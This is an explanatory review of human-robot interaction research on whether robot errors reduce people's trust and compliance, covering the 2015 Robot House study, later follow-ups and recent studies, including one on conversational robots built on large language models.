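By July 2026, the academic database Scopus had counted 569 citations of the 2015 paper by Salem and colleagues, according to the University of Hertfordshire. Washburn and colleagues cited it as evidence that people trust household robots too much. Dautenhahn herself, writing with Rossi and others, cited it in *A matter of consequences* as evidence that people are willing to follow a robot despite its earlier failures.

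At least one recent paper misdescribes the experiment. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) wrote that it compared cognitive and physical errors and found cognitive ones especially damaging. But the robot's single faulty mode mixed both kinds, so the experiment couldn't separate their effects.

Later studies only partly support the finding. Errors often lower people's ratings of a robot, though less consistently than researchers expected in 2015. Errors also change what people do in some experiments but not in others. A direct replication would be the best test, but the only attempt seems to be a small student project by Kannan and colleagues, which changed the tasks.

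### Follow-ups from 2016 to 2022

The orange juice result is most often compared with an evacuation experiment that Paul Robinette and colleagues published in 2016. As Washburn and colleagues describe it, a robot led people down a hallway to a meeting room. Smoke then filled the hallway, an alarm sounded, and the robot pointed to an exit that the participants did not know. All of them followed the robot, even when it had made a navigation error earlier.

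In one respect this is stronger evidence than the lunch at the Robot House, because a navigation error bears directly on whether a robot can find the way out of a building. However, only a third of the participants noticed the doorway they had come in by, so many may not have known there was another way out. An experiment in which everybody follows the robot also can't show whether errors make people somewhat less inclined to follow it.

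Accounts of this experiment also conflict. Flook, Shrinah and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust*, wrote that people followed the robot except when they had seen it go wrong on the first tour. Washburn and colleagues reported that people stopped following only when the robot had never worked, or when it pointed to a dark room blocked by a couch. Washburn's account is probably right, because Rossi and colleagues also took the experiment to show that people disregarded earlier failures.

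Robinette's group got a different result in 2017, according to Flook and colleagues. People had to get out of a simulated maze within a time limit, and they were less willing to follow a guide robot that was too slow or failed entirely.

Other follow-ups cast doubt on the part of the 2015 finding that had seemed safe, that faults change how people rate a robot. Sarkar and colleagues found that faults in an assembly robot did not significantly change people's ratings of it. In a 2019 paper that shared an author with that study, Flook and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier results on faulty robots.

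In their first experiment, a robot guided 100 people through building a toy car. For some, it knocked parts off the table, and for others, it gave a wrong instruction that later left them unable to finish without help. People who saw either error reported less trust, but they were not significantly less willing to work with the robot again in a home, a factory or an office, or to let it care for a relative. This looks like the 2015 pattern, but the questionnaire recorded only what people said they would do. The evidence is also weak, because the researchers compared five ratings and only one differed. A gap that large would arise by chance 3% of the time on a single rating, but up to 15% of the time on at least one of five (the writer's own calculation).

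The second experiment measured how close 60 people would stand to a robot after it had knocked over a pile of objects or mistaken the experimenter's gender. They walked closer to the faulty robot than to the one that had made no error, the opposite of what one would expect if distance measures distrust. But they told the faulty robot to stop sooner when it drove towards them. They also rated it as less humanlike, as participants had in 2015. The type of error made no significant difference in either experiment, and in the first, acknowledging the mistake didn't help the robot.

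Flook and colleagues thought their results gave reason to doubt laboratory experiments on trust. They argued that nothing serious could go wrong while building a toy, that volunteers probably liked robots to begin with, and that people may have been rating their trust in the experimenter. They classed only one of the eleven earlier studies they tabulated, the evacuation experiment, as taking place in a natural environment. They asked researchers to run more replications and publish negative results.

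One partial remedy is to make the request after the experiment seems to have ended. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), researchers told participants that the study was over. While the participants waited for their course credits, a robot brought in a tablet and invited them to fill in a 300-question survey. The researchers measured compliance by how many questions they agreed to answer. Participants were giving up their own time and had less reason to think they had to obey for the sake of the study. Nobody seems to have tried this with a robot that had just made mistakes.

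Washburn and colleagues moved their experiment out of the laboratory and into a university library in Nevada. Students followed a delivery robot and dropped off packages where it stopped. One stop was in front of an emergency exit with a sign warning of an alarm. Nobody opened the door, even when the robot waited for a minute.

This contrasts less with the 2015 study than it seems to, because the robot only beeped and never asked anyone to open the door. Students weren't sure what it wanted. When it nudged the door instead, all three people who saw this thought it was malfunctioning, and one ran back to the start to report it. The researchers concluded that a fault can change what people do if it is obvious enough, but three people are too few to establish that.

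They also proposed two explanations for compliance in earlier studies. The first was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes and actions don't match. They attribute the foot-in-the-door effect to it, and count volunteering for a study as the first small request. This could apply to the Robot House, where it would raise compliance equally in both modes. But everyone in the library had volunteered too, so the experiment had no comparison that could test the idea.

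The second was selective attention, or failing to notice something obvious while concentrating on something else. At a different stop, 6 of 14 individuals or groups noticed an emergency exit beside them when the robot used only sounds, and none of 6 did when it spoke. By the writer's own calculation, that difference could easily be due to chance. Selective attention might explain why people in a smoky hallway overlooked a door, but it can't explain the 2015 result, because those participants had noticed the robot's faults.

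### Dautenhahn's later work on severe and early errors

The robot's wrong turns in the 2015 study were minor. Dautenhahn, Alessandra Rossi and two other colleagues later studied whether serious errors damage trust more, and whether it matters when they happen.

In an online study, people imagined living with Jace, a virtual robot, as it carried out ten tasks. One group saw it do everything correctly. For the other four groups, it got the first three and last three tasks wrong, with either severe or trivial errors in each set. A severe error might be bringing the user a dishwasher tablet instead of paracetamol, or charging a phone in the toaster. Trivial ones included picking up the wrong jigsaw piece.

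Participants then imagined that the kitchen had caught fire. They could leave the fire to Jace, fight it themselves, fight it together with Jace, or get out and call the fire brigade. Their choice tests reliance on the robot, but only in an imagined emergency. The test is also imperfect because calling the fire brigade is sensible however good the robot is.

Among the 154 people whose answers the team analysed, the robot's errors clearly affected what people said they would do about the fire, not just their opinion of the robot. People who had seen no errors were more likely than the others to leave the fire to Jace. Those who had seen severe errors at both the beginning and the end were more likely to refuse its help.

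The evidence on timing is much weaker. In the online study, one group had severe errors first and trivial ones last, and another had the reverse. But when the team broke down the choices, it found significant departures only for the flawless robot and the one with severe errors throughout. The claim that early errors reduce trust more than later ones therefore rests mainly on a second study, which had six participants.

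Those six visited the Robot House twice a week for three weeks. The robot made serious errors on the first day for three of them and on the last day for the other three. It told a visitor something the participant had confided, and an experimenter rushed into the kitchen pretending that the robot had left the gas on. At the end, a fire alarm sounded and the robot asked what to do. None of the three people who had seen the errors on the first day chose to rely on the robot, but all three who had seen them on the last day did. Two of them left the robot to deal with the fire, and one offered to help it.

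With three people in each group, this is the most lopsided result possible, and it would still happen by chance one time in ten (the writer's own calculation). No result from groups this small could have reached the usual level of statistical significance. Rossi and colleagues acknowledged that larger trials were needed.

When the robot asked the six participants whether it had made any errors, they said it hadn't. Yet when they rated the same incidents by how serious the consequences were, their ratings were much as the researchers had expected. The team suspected that people were reluctant to criticise the robot in its presence, which would mean that what people report about a robot depends partly on who asks them.

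Participants also said they would trust the robot to remind them to take medicines, but not to deal with a threat to a loved one's life. They evidently considered reminders low-risk, though the 2015 group's overdose example shows why that can be a mistake.

These two studies should count only once, because Rossi and colleagues say their paper summarises work they had already reported in 2017 and 2018. However, the survey they used to sort errors by severity had different participants.

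The studies also disagree about personality. Flook and colleagues report that in the 2015 study, more extroverted and emotionally stable people felt closer to the robot. In the online study, agreeable and conscientious people were more inclined to trust Jace with the fire. In their own study, Flook and colleagues found no link between personality and trust. Rossi and colleagues tested so many combinations of traits and outcomes that some would probably have looked significant by chance.

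### Two recent experiments

Manor and colleagues measured both reported trust and behaviour, as the Hertfordshire group had. They paired each of 80 students with a robot dog, which a hidden researcher controlled. Student and dog first took turns searching a yard for cubes that held the key to a code. The dog either found useful cubes or mostly failed. It also either followed the student and danced when they found a useful cube, or kept its distance and ignored them.

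The students then worked on nine picture puzzles of the sort found in intelligence tests. The dog stood beside the answer it recommended, and five of its recommendations were wrong. The researchers counted how often students gave the wrong answers the dog had recommended.

The dog's attentiveness made up for its incompetence. Students reported about as much trust in an attentive dog that had failed in the yard as in a dog that had succeeded, and followed its wrong answers about as often. They reported much less trust in a dog that had failed and also ignored them. They also followed fewer of its wrong answers, although that difference only just reached statistical significance. One student said "It was like me" about an attentive but incompetent dog they had worked with.

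This may explain the 2015 result. The robot at the Robot House played the host in both modes, and its manner may have led people to comply despite its mistakes, although the mistakes still lowered its ratings.

Manor and colleagues present attentiveness as a benefit. They suggest that a friendly robotic arm in a warehouse could keep a worker's trust even if it made occasional errors. But their experiment counted how often people accepted bad advice, and by that measure the attentive dog caused overreliance. The students had nothing to lose by agreeing with it, and the researchers had warned them that it was still learning, so the effect might be smaller where mistakes have serious consequences.

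In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss, which gave them a financial reason to be careful. They also rated their confidence in the bet. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

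The table shows how much the average score changed after people had watched the robot succeed or fail once.

| What the robot did | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
| Reached for the bottle, then froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 |
| Put the bottle in the bin | +1.31 |

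People did act on what they had seen. On average, videos that ended in failure lowered the score and those that ended in success raised it, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The evidence that some kinds of failure lowered the score more than others is weaker, and fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for running several tests.

The study's much larger size must partly explain why errors mattered here when they had made no clear difference in 2015. The failure was also directly relevant, since people had to bet on the task the robot had just attempted. They had money at stake, and the coin gave them an easy alternative. A guest at the Robot House had none of these reasons to act on the robot's mistakes. But betting measures reliance, and people may find it easier to bet against a robot in a video than to refuse one standing in front of them.

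The betting study also counts against the idea that early errors do lasting harm. After watching two further successes, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. Those whose first video had ended in failure were still a little less confident, averaging 3.88 against 4.58. But missing a bottle is much less serious than revealing someone's secret, and people may forgive it sooner.

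### Who decides what counts as a failure?

In the betting study, 42% of the people who saw the robot throw away a reusable flask thought it had succeeded. The researchers had counted this as a failure because the bottle was still on the table.

Muravyov and Cila (2026), in *Designing with Fallibility*, argue that research on robot failure gives too little thought to such disagreements. They looked at how researchers study failure and found that designers usually decide what counts as a failure, while users are treated mainly as sources of data. They mention the 2015 experiment once, as an example of work that sorts users into categories taken from the experimental design, and cite Dautenhahn and Rossi's survey of error severity as an example of a scale defined by researchers.

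The second criticism is only partly fair. The researchers did write the scenarios, but members of the public rated how severe the errors were. Participants in the later online study judged putting leftovers in the washing machine to be less serious than the survey had suggested, and the team reported the difference. Dautenhahn also co-wrote a 2025 review of social norms in human-robot interaction that, according to Muravyov and Cila, highlights how people's perception of failure varies between cultures.

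Muravyov and Cila's criticism of treating the user as a lone individual applies better to the 2015 experiment, in which each guest dealt with the robot alone. They point out that care home staff often restart a robot, explain what went wrong and calm a distressed resident. A care worker might notice that a robot had repeated a medication reminder and step in before anyone took a second dose. An experiment with one guest and one robot leaves out both that safeguard and the work it takes.

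Muravyov and Cila also object to treating every loss of trust as damage to repair. Sometimes a failure shows that a robot is unsuitable for the job, and the user is right to mistrust it. This fits the distinction between overreliance and underreliance, and is a useful caution about studies such as Manor and colleagues', in which continued trust in a faulty robot counts as a success.

### Robots that hold a conversation

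The robot in the 2015 study made errors that people could see. Many newer robots use large language models to hold open-ended conversations, and they fail in other ways. Cao (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, lists misunderstanding what users want, interrupting them and failing to respond. The challenge gave researchers 16 hours of recorded conversations in which to detect such failures, labelled with the robot's errors and the moments when users seemed to want to correct it.

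*Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) calls unreliability a major barrier to trust in such robots. It describes conversations in Sweden between older adults and a robot that interrupted them, repeated itself, answered slowly and gave outdated information. The robot used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so robots using newer models may make these errors less often.

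These sources describe how conversational robots fail, but they don't test whether people keep doing what the robots ask. The 2015 result may not carry over to these robots. People can easily tell when a robot interrupts them, but outdated advice about a medicine may sound just like good advice. Someone who doesn't notice the error has no reason to rate the robot lower or refuse its next request.
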